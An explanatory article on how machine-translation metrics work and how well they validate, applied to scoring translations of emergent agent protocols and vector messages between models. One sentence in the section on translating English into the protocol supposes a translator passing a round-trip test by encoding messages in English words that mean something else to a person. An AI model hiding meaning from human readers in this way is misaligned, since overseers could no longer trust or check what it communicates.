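# What machine-translation metric validation teaches about scoring translations of agent protocols

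## What is being scored, and how do translation metrics work?

Machine translation metrics are programs that score the quality of a translation. Developers have relied on them for more than twenty years because human judges are expensive and can take weeks, which is too slow for someone who changes a system every day. Most metrics compare the system's output with a human translation of the same text, assuming that the closer the two are, the better the output.

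The same metrics are now also used in emergent communication, a field in which researchers train artificial agents, usually small neural networks, on a task they can only do together, and leave them to work out their own signals. The resulting code is called an emergent protocol. Nobody designed it, and no dictionary of it exists. To learn what the messages mean, researchers build a translator that turns them into natural-language text, then score its English with these metrics, which were built for human languages such as Czech, Chinese and German.

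### One message and its translation

Most of this work uses a referential game, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) traces back to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game. A sender network receives a target, such as a photograph, and emits a short string of symbols as a message. A receiver network gets the message and several photographs, and must pick out the target from the others, which are called distractors. At the start, the symbols mean nothing. In the plain version that *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes, training adjusts the sender and receiver together as one system, so any regularity that helps the receiver choose correctly tends to persist.

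Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, ran such games with photographs of everyday scenes and nine distractors per round. Each message had six symbols from an inventory of 64, plus a symbol to mark the end. After training, the receiver found the target in about 70 to 80 percent of rounds, depending on how similar the distractors were, against about 14 percent for untrained agents. One message reads:

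s35 s40 s40 s40 s40 s40 s32

Their translator rendered it as "A man on a court with a tennis racket," but the photograph's human caption is "A woman on a court with a tennis racket."

That translation is nearly a good caption for the photograph, but the score should measure whether the English text has the same meaning as the message, which may carry much less than the photograph does. In this round the experimenters drew the distractors at random from the whole collection, so the sender may have needed to convey only "tennis" to distinguish the target from, say, a fire hydrant and a giraffe. If so, the translator added the man, the court and the racket. With harder distractors, the message has to carry more. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that a distractor which differs from the target in one detail forces that detail into the message. It may be a detail that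 a person wouldn't mention. When every distractor showed the same kind of object as the target, Levy and colleagues suspected that their agents were relying on camera angle, background and object size instead.

How the translator learned English also matters. Levy and colleagues had no messages with known translations to train on, so they took a language model that already knew English and trained it further on the agents' messages and a separate set of image captions. They then had it translate back and forth between the two, correcting it when the round trip failed to return the original. A system trained this way will produce something that looks like a caption for almost any message.

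### Adequacy and fluency

In machine translation, the source is the text to be translated, the candidate is the translation being evaluated, and the reference is a human translation that evaluators treat as correct. Evaluators usually divide quality into adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves, and fluency, which is how natural and grammatical it is, judged from the translation alone.

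Fluency and adequacy call for different evidence, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. A reader can judge fluency from the candidate translation alone, but judging adequacy also requires the source, because adequacy is a relation between the two texts. Gain and colleagues count what the source leaves open as part of its meaning. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. A translation that specifies whose it was, when the target language doesn't require this, has added information.

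The tennis message fits this description well. If the message contains no information about the player's sex, then "man" and "woman" both add something, and "person" would have been adequate. The captioner wrote "woman" because they were looking at the photograph, not the message.

A score can apply to a translator as a whole, averaged over a test set (the system level), or to one output (the segment level). For agents, a segment is one message. A metric also needs testing, and meta-evaluation does this by comparing the metric's scores with human judgments of the same translations, at either level.

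### BLEU, worked by hand

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed the metric of the same name as a stand-in for human judges. BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate translation shares with one or more reference translations. It does not use the source text, and it needs no knowledge of any language beyond word boundaries.

The obvious count is precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Precision alone is easy to fool. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count: a word earns credit at most as often as it occurs in a reference (where there are several, in the one that uses it most). "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision falls to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams.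 For a whole test set,

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all candidates) ÷ (n-grams in all candidates)

BLEU combines p₁ to p₄, which fell roughly exponentially as n grew in the original experiments. A plain average would mostly reflect p₁, the figure for single words, so Papineni and colleagues used the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers.

Length needs a separate correction. The candidate "of the" would get perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase. Long candidates already pay for their surplus words through lower precision, so the correction only has to handle short ones. With c as the total length of the candidates and r as the total length of the references (for each candidate, the reference closest to it in length), the brevity penalty is

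BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

and the full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Now suppose the reference, "a giraffe standing next to a tree", correctly states what an agent's message means. Candidate A, "a zebra standing next to a tree", matches the reference as follows.

| n | n-grams of candidate A that occur in the reference | pₙ |
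|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, standing, next, to, a, tree | 6/7 |
| 2 | standing next, next to, to a, a tree | 4/6 |
| 3 | standing next to, next to a, to a tree | 3/5 |
| 4 | standing next to a, next to a tree | 2/4 |

The product is 6/35, or about 0.171, and its fourth root is about 0.64. Both sentences have seven words, so r/c is 1, the penalty is e⁰ = 1, and BLEU stays at 0.64. This score is very high even though the translation names the wrong animal.

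Candidate B is "tall spotted animal by some branches". It shares no words with the reference, so every precision is zero and BLEU is 0. But B is more accurate than A. Someone choosing from a set of photographs would pick the giraffe after reading B and a zebra after reading A.

A third candidate, "a giraffe beside a tree", is correct and lacks B's odd wording, but it also scores 0. Four of its five words and two of its four word pairs match the reference, but none of its three-word runs do, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean was harsh in this way, but they expected the problem to vanish in a test set of reasonable size, where some three- and four-word runs are bound to match. Later users who wanted scores for single sentences added smoothed versions that avoid the hard zero.

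BLEU is meant for comparing systems over many sentences, and the BLEU paper warns that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgment. For example, a system is unfairly penalized if it writes "East Asian economy" where all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". Every competing system runs the same risk, so the unfairness should cancel out when systems are compared over enough text, with references from several human translators of different styles. Someone who wants to know what one agent message means has neither that much text nor such varied references.

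The number of references also affects the score. On about 500 sentences of news, the same human translation scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. The tennis translation from the real experiment, scored against its one printed caption without the full stop, has precisions of 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, which gives a BLEU of 0.75. As with the zebra, one wrong noun lowers the score only a little when the rest of the sentence is a stock phrase.

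### Matching vectors instead of words

BERTScore is meant to give credit for paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) motivate it in *BERTScore* with an example whose reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the right meaning.

The inputs are the same as for BLEU, a candidate and a reference, but this metric uses a pretrained language model, BERT or a related model, trained on large amounts of raw text to fill in missing words. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a long vector of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. Tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

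The metric then matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the candidate and averages the cosines to get recall, R. It does the same for each token in the candidate against the reference to get precision, P, and combines the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Users can also weight rare words more heavily than common ones, since "giraffe" is more informative than "a".

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences get fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each score x to (x − b) / (1 − b), where the floor b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. This makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking of systems.

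BERTScore compares word vectors from a model already trained on the target language, and needs no human ratings or source text. On the giraffe example it should penalize candidate B less than BLEU does, since it can match "branches" with "tree" and "animal" with "giraffe". It is much less certain to score B above A, because six of A's seven words appear exactly in the reference, and "zebra" and "giraffe" occur in much the same sentences, which tends to give them similar vectors. Negation causes a similar problem. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that embedding metrics can treat a sentence and its negation as close in meaning.

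### How people rate translations

The next family of metrics learns from human ratings, so it helps to know what those ratings are.

The oldest method is to rate translations on a short scale. For the first test of BLEU, Papineni and colleagues asked two groups of ten people to rate 250 pairs of a Chinese sentence and an English translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other were native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could read both the source and the translation. The translations came from three machines and two humans. The English speakers clearly preferred the human translator who was a native English speaker to the one who was not, while the bilingual group could not reliably tell the two apart. Papineni and colleagues took this as a sign that the bilingual raters had attended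 more to adequacy. Other evaluations ask for adequacy and fluency on separate scales.

Most rating data today comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for metrics. Its older rating method is direct assessment, in which a rater, generally not an expert, scores each translation from 0 to 100. This is cheap enough to cover nearly 50 language pairs, but raters use the scale differently, so researchers often convert each person's scores to distances from that person's average. The quality of the ratings also varies. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) excluded the 2021 ratings of translations into English because training on them made a metric worse.

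Since 2020 WMT has also used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error in the text and label it by category (accuracy, fluency, style and so on) and severity, rather than giving an overall rating. In the WMT scheme a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5. A perfect score is 0, and the traditional maximum is 25. Annotators who knew what the giraffe message meant would probably mark one major error in candidate A, for "zebra", and a few minor ones in candidate B, for vagueness and clumsy English. That could easily reverse BLEU's ranking. MQM costs much more than direct assessment, so it is available for only a handful of language pairs.

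In error span annotation, a recent compromise, expert raters mark errors and their severities and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. An indirect method is to have an editor correct the candidate and use the amount of editing as the score.

Ratings serve to test metrics as well as to train them. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used a simple statistic from WMT for the segment level. Take pairs of translations of the same source where people rated one clearly higher. Count the pairs that the metric puts in the same order (concordant) and the pairs that it puts in the opposite order or scores as equal (discordant). Then

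τ = (concordant − discordant) ÷ (concordant + discordant)

A metric that fully agrees with people scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. Metrics have generally done worse on single segments than on whole systems.

All of these methods assume that someone can tell what the translation should mean. MQM annotators at WMT work directly from the source, while other raters may work from a reference that a bilingual person wrote. Nobody is bilingual in an emergent protocol and a human language, so nobody can judge its translations in either way.

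### Metrics that learn from ratings

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) takes a candidate translation and a reference and predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. It uses BERT to turn the pair of sentences into a single vector, then adds one layer that converts the vector to a number. Training this model directly on WMT ratings worked fairly well, but ratings are scarce, and a model trained only on errors from 2015 may misjudge systems from 2019.

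So BLEURT went through a warm-up stage before it trained on human ratings. This stage used 1.8 million Wikipedia passages, altered automatically in three ways: a language model replaced some words, a translation program translated passages into another language and back, and a script deleted words at random. This gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. For each pair, the model had to predict values that a computer can work out without human help, including the BLEU score, the BERTScore, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. BLEURT therefore needs knowledge of English and training on some thousands of rated translations.

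COMET scores a candidate translation by comparing it with both the source and a reference translation. Rei and colleagues used an encoder, a network that converts text to vectors, which had already been trained on text in many languages. The encoder processes each of the three texts separately, and COMET averages each text's token vectors into one sentence vector, giving s for the source, h for the candidate (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. COMET then compares these vectors number by number, using the products h·s and h·r and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. A small network takes these four comparisons, along with h and r, and outputs a score. Training moves that score towards human ratings. One version was trained on MQM annotations of customer-support chats and another on editing effort. A third, with a somewhat different design, was trained to place the better of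 two translations closer to both source and reference.

Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector s out of the list because it gave almost no gain in early experiments, though the comparisons with the source did help. COMET still relies mainly on the reference, as Gain and colleagues found when they substituted wrong sources and wrong references.

MetricX, from Google, is the most heavily trained of the group. The 2024 version joins source, candidate and reference into one labelled text and passes it through a language model with 13 billion parameters, which outputs a number on the MQM scale, so a lower score is better. It is trained first on direct assessment data, for breadth, and then mostly on MQM data, for quality. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues also added artificial bad translations, because the human-rated data contains too few examples of certain failures, such as fluent sentences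 unrelated to the source. They made examples of that failure by using another segment's reference as the translation and giving it the worst possible score, 25.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which is built on a newer language model that supports over 140 languages. Its input includes the source language's name written out in words, which is easy to provide for Czech but awkward for a code that two networks recently invented.

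BLEURT, like BLEU and BERTScore, does not take the source text as input, so it can score translations of agent messages without modification. However, it was trained on human ratings of news translations, and Sellam and colleagues name a change of subject matter between training and use as a known danger for trained metrics.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also score translations. The prompt contains the candidate, the source or reference (or both), and instructions, often with a rubric that describes what each score means. The model outputs a score or a preference between two candidates. Some variants instead use the probability that the model assigns to the text, and others train the model further to apply a rubric.

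The judge model's input is whatever the prompt contains, and the model must already know every language in it. It needs no training on translation ratings, though it has usually been trained extensively to follow instructions. Oliva and colleagues, who survey metrics for generated text in general, report that such judges often agree with people more than older metrics do, and more still when the prompt asks for reasons. They also report that rewording the prompt can change the score for the same text, that judges tend to favour long answers, and that polished answers with factual errors may still score well.

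GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues trained on professional error annotations, works more like an MQM annotator than an examiner. It lists the faulty stretches of a translation, with a category and severity for each. In the giraffe example, it would ideally list "zebra", which would be more useful than a number alone. To do that, it needs a reference or a source that it can interpret.

### Scoring without a reference

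Reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation, take only the source and the candidate translation. MetricX can work with or without a reference because some of its training examples omit one. Language-model judges can also work without references. People usually use reference-free metrics because references cost money and many texts have none. Gain and colleagues argue that this should be the normal way to judge adequacy, because the source determines what a translation has to preserve.

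Reference-free metrics don't need a correct translation, which nobody has for agent messages, but they do need an encoder that has learned the source language. The encoders in COMET and MetricX learned their languages from enormous amounts of text that people wrote about the world. No such text exists in a newly invented protocol, so no pretrained encoder has learned one. A reference-free metric will still return a score for "s35 s40 s40 s40 s40 s40 s32", but it will process the message as a run of letters and digits, and the resulting vectors will contain no information about tennis. The score will most likely depend on the English side, so at best it measures fluency.

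Levy and colleagues in effect trained an encoder on the messages, since their translator places messages and English captions in a shared vector space. But the translator learned this arrangement without any message of known meaning, so the arrangement is a guess, and the translations come from the same guess. If the translator has wrongly matched a group of messages with tennis, a metric that uses its encoder will score the tennis translations highly. A separately trained encoder might score them differently, which would be worth knowing, but the difference would not show which encoder was wrong. Training a metric on human ratings, as COMET does, could not settle this either, because the raters would first need to know the protocol.

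One network, the receiver, can interpret the code, but it turns messages into choices among photographs and cannot process English.

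## How have translations of agent messages been scored so far?

Nobody can supply a correct translation of an agent message, so researchers have instead compared translations with the sender's situation, a caption of the photograph the sender received, or the photograph itself. The choice matters because a translation can fit a photograph well and still misstate the message.

### Comparing beliefs

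Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, used no reference translations. Their agents played three games, sending each other vectors of 64 numbers instead of strings of symbols. In two of the games, a speaker had to point out one of two colours, or one of two bird photographs, to a listener. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. For human messages, they took colour names and bird descriptions from existing datasets and recruited pairs of people online to play the driving game. These pairs played close to 400 games and sent more than 2,000 messages.

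For each agent message, their translator picks one of the words or phrases that people used, so every translation is something a person wrote, and fluency is hardly an issue. Choosing the right one is difficult because an agent and a person may talk about different things even when they face the same situation. For example, one driver might give an exact position, while another might only announce that they are entering the intersection.

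Andreas and colleagues therefore compared what a listener would believe. Let z be the agent's message, z′ a human phrase, x_a the speaker's situation and x_b the listener's. On receiving z, a listener can work out how probable each speaker situation is, p(x_a | z, x_b), from how likely a speaker in that situation would be to send z. The phrase z′ leads to a belief of its own. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

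KL = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) × log [ p(x_a | z, x_b) ÷ p(x_a | z′, x_b) ]

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible situations. It is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The final measure, q(z, z′), averages this divergence over the situations in which speakers are likely to use both messages, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

If a zebra is the only distractor in the giraffe example, an agent message might make the receiver 90 percent sure of the giraffe. "Tall spotted animal by some branches" might make a person 80 percent sure of it, and "a zebra standing next to a tree" only 10 percent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.04 for the first phrase and 1.76 for the second, so the first is the better translation by this measure, although BLEU ranked the second higher.

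Andreas and colleagues rejected a different definition, on which a good translation makes the listener act correctly. In their example, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. The speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's only has words for shapes with few sides and shapes with many. "Many" gives the listener the truer belief, but only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever, so a translator that aims at success has to mislead the listener. A translator that aims at true beliefs loses little reward, at least in idealised games with one message and rewards between 0 and 1. If q is no more than D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of expected reward, which is 0.2 when D is 0.02.

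Andreas and colleagues scored the translations with a guessing game in which a listener gets a translation and two situations and has to say which situation the speaker was in. They trained a simple model to play the listener, based only on which words occur in the translation, and checked its choices against people's. The model made the same choice as people 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for both birds and driving, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

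On driving, the model listener guessed correctly 57 percent of the time when belief matching chose the translation, compared with 50 percent for random phrases. It scored 45 percent with the conventional criterion, which picks the phrase that occurs most often in the situations where the agent sends the message. The same listener scored 77 percent on messages that people had written, so belief matching closed only about a quarter of the gap between chance and human messages. Belief matching also scored highest on colours and birds. On colours, the listener did slightly better with translated agent messages than with people's own colour names.

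The guessing game is less strict than the KL criterion. The criterion compares a translation with what the message conveys, while the game only tests whether the listener picks the right situation. The player in the target photograph was a woman. If the other photograph shows a fire hydrant, "tennis" and "a man on a court with a tennis racket" both lead to the right guess, so the error does not affect the score. The word "man" would mislead the listener only if the other photograph showed a man playing tennis.

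Success in the original task was even less sensitive to the translation method. Andreas and colleagues replayed human driving games with an agent as the partner and translated the human messages for it. The completion rate was 0.67 with both belief matching and the conventional criterion, and 0.64 with random phrases. Average reward separated the methods somewhat better, at 1.54 for belief matching, 1.49 for the conventional criterion and 1.35 for random phrases.

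The 83, 77 and 77 percent figures come from checking the model against people, but they measure only how well it reads English. Nobody rated whether a phrase preserved the meaning of an agent's vector.

### Captions as the reference

Most later scores for emergent protocols rely on captions, because the games use photographs and large collections of captioned photographs already exist. The people who wrote the captions saw the pictures but not the messages, so a caption is in effect a guess at what the message means.

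Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, scored translations to rate the protocol, not the translator. They wanted to predict which protocols would be useful for pretraining a language model that later learns a human language from a small amount of data, without the heavy computation of training a model on each protocol. They had the sender produce a message for each captioned photograph, trained a translator to turn messages into captions, and scored its output with ROUGE-L.

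ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of each text. "A zebra standing next to a tree" shares six of its seven words with "a giraffe standing next to a tree", so it scores 0.86. As with BLEU, most of the score comes from the sentence frame.

Yao and colleagues tested this predictor on 200 snapshots of agents in training, from five versions of the game. The translation score correlated at 0.76 with how well a language model later learned Romanian, and at 0.83 with how well it learned Hebrew. The agents' accuracy in their own game was a slightly worse predictor, at 0.67 and 0.74. Topographic similarity, a popular measure of whether similar pictures get similar messages, had almost no correlation with either. In one exception, the translation score was higher for an inventory of 4,035 symbols than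 for one of 10,000, but the larger inventory was better for the language model.

That is decent evidence that the score predicts usefulness. It has a problem as a score for translations, though, because it combines at least two quantities. A low score may mean that the messages contain little about the photographs, or that they contain plenty in a form so unlike English that this translator could not learn it in time. Yao and colleagues limited the translator to two passes through the data to give protocols that resemble English an advantage. They also kept the translator's design the same so that differences in score would come from the protocols. Evaluating a translator requires the reverse, a fixed protocol and competing translators. Even then, the best possible score would depend on how much of a caption's content the messages contain.

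A translator trained on pairs of messages and captions learns what captioners tend to write about the pictures that get a certain message. If most giraffes in the collection stand near trees, it will learn to write "tree" after a giraffe message that carries no information about trees, and this will usually raise its ROUGE-L score.

Yao and colleagues favoured an automatic measure over inspection by hand, which is harder to standardise, and did not collect human adequacy ratings. They did print some messages beside their captions and noted possible patterns, such as messages for indoor scenes beginning with the same symbol twice or more.

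### The best of five captions

Levy and colleagues trained their translator without any pairs of messages and captions, and used the captions of the test photographs only for scoring. Each photograph has five captions. Levy and colleagues reasoned that a good translation should resemble at least one of them, since annotators notice different things, so they reported the highest of the five scores.

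They compared protocols from four versions of the game, which differ in their distractors. In the "random" game, the distractors can be anything. In the "category" game, they contain the same kind of object as the target, such as another giraffe, and in the "supercategory" game, they contain something from the same broad group, such as a cow. In the "inter-category" game, each distractor comes from a different category, though the photographs may still share objects. The table gives BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

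| Source of the messages | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category game | 9.21 | 0.370 | 0.730 | 0.191 |
| Category game | 7.41 | 0.361 | 0.734 | 0.180 |
| Random game | 6.85 | 0.352 | 0.729 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory game | 6.08 | 0.343 | 0.730 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 0.071 | 0.173 | 0.543 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | 5.65 | 0.356 | 0.74 | not reported |

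The tennis translation would score 75 on this scale, about eleven times the average for its game. It is one of a set of examples that Levy and colleagues selected from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so these examples show the translator at its best, as measured by BLEU. Even these translations can contain large errors. For a photograph captioned "A dog laying on a bed with a stuffed animal", the translation is "A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal". Without the full stops, its BLEU score against that caption is 66.

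The Chinese captions were meant to show what the method can do with a real language. Levy and colleagues trained the same kind of translator on about 30,000 Chinese captions, again without pairs, and its BLEU score was lower than for any of the trained agents. They suggest that Chinese is richer than the agents' codes, or that there were too few Chinese captions. In one printed example, the system translated a Chinese sentence about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." A reader of Chinese can see that the animals and their number are wrong and that "lush" has been added. The agents' translator also wrote "a lush green field" for a message about sheep. That phrase may be a correct translation, or it may just be how captions in the English training data tend to end, and BLEU cannot distinguish the two.

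Levy and colleagues could also have used the Chinese run to validate the metrics, by having bilingual people rate those translations for adequacy and comparing the ratings with the scores, for the same translator and the same kind of text. They report no human ratings of any translations, Chinese or agent, in the main text or the appendices.

### When one message covers many photographs

A caption describes one photograph, but the agents reuse messages heavily. In the four games, only about 1 to 7 percent of the messages for test photographs were ones the sender had never used in training. Levy and colleagues examined this reuse in a side experiment limited to photographs with a single labelled concept. For 67 percent of the messages, more than half of the photographs that got the message belonged to one broad group. That share exceeded nine tenths for only 23 percent of the messages.

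The right translation of a message will often be vaguer than any of the five captions. A message may convey only "an animal outdoors", and that translation would score badly against all five. A translator that guesses "a herd of sheep" will score well when the guess matches the captions.

The same issue complicates the most obvious error that Levy and colleagues found. One translation ends with "and a mouse", though no mouse is visible in the photograph. They call this a hallucination and suggest that the translator had learned to write captions of a certain length and so filled the remaining space. This is plausible, and they saw other translations that begin well and end with something unrelated. But if the sender uses that message for many photographs of desks, most of which show a computer mouse, the mouse could be part of what the message conveys. To find out, someone would have to look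 at all the photographs for which the sender uses the message, not just this one.

### Comparing the text with the photograph

CLIPScore, a metric from image captioning, judges a caption without a reference text. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared vector space, and measures the cosine between the image's vector and the caption's vector. A correct caption can therefore score well even if its wording is unusual.

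By this measure the translations look weaker. They score 0.176 to 0.191, compared with 0.151 for untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions, so they close between a fifth and a third of the gap. Levy and colleagues consider 0.19 acceptable because CLIP tends to give low scores to complex images, but the real captions scored 0.29 on images from the same collection. The standard errors are also large, at about 0.02. The four games differ from each other by less than that, and the supercategory game beats the untrained agents by only slightly more than that.

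The two kinds of score don't agree very well. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR (a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms and different endings) had a correlation of 0.72 with one another, but only 0.26 with the CLIP score. Levy and colleagues attribute the low correlation with CLIP to the many ways people can describe one picture. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR are all based on matching the same words in the same captions, so their agreement is not much more evidence than a single metric would provide.

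A high correlation with CLIP would not have validated the overlap metrics either, because CLIPScore compares the English text with the photograph without using the message. If the message conveys only "tennis", a full and accurate description of the player, the court and the crowd gets a higher CLIP score than the correct translation, "tennis".

Levy and colleagues also compared scores between pairs of agents that had played the same game from different random starting points. A photograph whose translation scored well for one pair was no more likely to score well for another. They conclude that each pair develops its own code and that the translator captures different aspects of each. This is some evidence that high scores don't just come from easily described photographs, which would score well for every pair. But noise would produce the same pattern, and BLEU is known to be noisy when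 it scores single translations.

### What the untrained agents leave open

Levy and colleagues base much of their case on a comparison with agents that never learned the game. BLEU falls from between 6 and 9 to almost zero for these agents' messages, and they say that this strengthens confidence in the translations of trained agents' messages.

The comparison with untrained agents shows that the trained agents' messages have some regularity that the translator can use. It is much weaker evidence that the translations are right, because the untrained agents' messages did not even produce caption-like English. Levy and colleagues found that between 57 and 70 percent of the word sequences in the trained agents' translations were absent from the training text, compared with 100 percent for untrained agents. The untrained agents' translations also had a much less varied vocabulary. Such text will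 score close to zero against any caption, so a translator could beat it just by writing plausible captions, whatever the messages meant.

A harder comparison could give each message the translator's fluent output for a different message. If the scores barely fell, they would mostly reflect whether the output sounds like a caption. Some of the printed examples suggest that mismatched pairs could score quite well. One message is translated as "A close up of a person holding a cell phone", and a different photograph has the caption "A man in a black shirt is holding a cell phone". The BLEU score of the first against the second is 26, nearly three times the best average in the table. One pair can't establish the average, and the drop over a whole test set, which Levy and colleagues do not report, might be large.

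### Translating English into the protocol

Levy and colleagues' system also translates captions into messages, and here the message the sender actually sent for the photograph serves as the reference. BLEU was much higher in this direction, ranging from 14.55 for the supercategory game to 39.31 for the category game. They take this as support for the idea that simple, practical codes are easier to translate.

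Unfortunately, messages in the category game are so repetitive that BLEU is hard to interpret. These are the messages for two men playing a video game and for a herd of sheep, without the end symbol:

s44 s53 s53 s53 s53 s53

s55 s53 s53 s53 s53 s53

The messages differ only in the first symbol, which presumably carries much of the meaning. If the translator produced the first message for the caption about sheep, that translation would still score 76. Levy and colleagues also report BERTScores of 0.94 to 0.96 for these translations, but with symbols such as "s44" and "s53", BERTScore can measure little more than how similar the strings are.

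As future work, they propose a better test that translates a message into English and back, then has the receiver judge how much of the original survived. Because the same system makes both translations, it could still pass by encoding the message in English words that mean something else to a person.

### Vectors between language models

Language models can also exchange vectors instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods for this, with a cut-off in July 2026. Some methods send vectors from a model's intermediate layers, and others send the stored results of its attention computations. Liu says people cannot interpret these messages without extra tools. The survey lists what to record for each method, including its tasks, output quality and efficiency, but the list has no measure of how faithfully text could render the messages.

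According to Liu, one token of text can carry about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Much of that capacity may carry nothing useful, but a short translation could be accurate in every word and still omit most of what the receiving model uses.

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured the effect of such omissions in chess. A strong chess engine advises a language model, which has to explain moves, comment on games or predict what human players will do. In one version, the advice is a text listing the engine's preferred moves with their probabilities and values. In the other, the language model also gets 32 vectors computed from the engine's internal state. The engine never learned to communicate, so this is not strictly an emergent protocol, although the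 network that converts the engine's state into vectors is trained.

The scores measure performance on the tasks. With text alone, the model matched human moves 45 percent of the time on the standard test, against 53 percent with the vectors. Its ranking of puzzles by how interesting players find them had a correlation of 0.08 with the players' votes with text alone, against 0.52 with the vectors. Harini and colleagues scored explanations of moves with BLEU-2, a version of BLEU that stops at word pairs. The explanations scored 33.2 with text alone and 45.8 with the vectors. For commentary they used G-eval, in which a language model judges relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, given the engine's analysis and a human commentary. The commentary scored 0.40 with text alone and 0.75 with the vectors. G-eval was also the training reward for commentary, so both versions had been trained to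 maximise the metric that later scored them.

Harini and colleagues ran the kind of control that the work on photographs lacks. When they shuffled the vectors, performance fell back towards that of the text-only version, and the same number of vectors from a plain encoding of the board didn't help much either. The gain therefore depends on what the engine's vectors contain.

Twelve skilled players also compared commentaries, and 72 percent of their 180 judgments favoured the version with vectors. The difference was larger for insight than for accuracy. The players could judge accuracy because they could see the board and knew chess. They rated the commentary, but nobody rated whether the engine's text was an adequate translation of its vectors. Even a faithful translation could lead to poor results if the language model failed to use it.

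## How well do metric scores agree with human judgment, for whole systems and for single outputs?

The studies of agent messages collected no human ratings of adequacy, so any confidence in their scores comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared metrics with human ratings since 2002. In those comparisons, metric scores usually agree with human ratings on which of two systems is better, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

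### Early correlations, and what inflated them

Papineni and colleagues compared average BLEU scores with average human ratings for the three machines and two human translators in their first test. The correlation was 0.99 with the ratings of the English speakers and 0.96 with those of the bilingual group. The usual statistic for this is Pearson's correlation,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

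where x is a system's metric score, y is its human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all systems. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend.

The correlation was based on only five points, which fell into two groups, machines and human translators. The best machine had a BLEU score of about 0.09, and the weaker human translator had about 0.19. Separating the two groups was enough to produce a high correlation, even if BLEU was unreliable within each group.

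Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, described cases where BLEU scores conflicted with human judgments. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, one entry ranked first in human judgments but sixth by BLEU. BLEU also badly underrated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones. Callison-Burch et al. concluded that BLEU suited comparisons between similar systems, or between versions of one system.

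In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) gathered 284 correlations from 34 papers. He judged that they supported using BLEU as a diagnostic for machine translation systems, but not to score individual texts or to test scientific hypotheses. Work on agents often uses BLEU to test hypotheses, for example to argue that one kind of game leads to a more translatable protocol.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed how much a single very bad system can inflate the correlation between metric scores and human judgment.

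| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 71 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 32 |
| D | 73 | 29 |
| E | 20 | 5 |

Among the first four systems, r is −0.4, so the metric tends to score the better systems lower. Including E raises r to 0.99, and any metric that scores E far below the others will get a similar result. Including the untrained agents that Levy and colleagues used as a baseline would have the same effect on a correlation.

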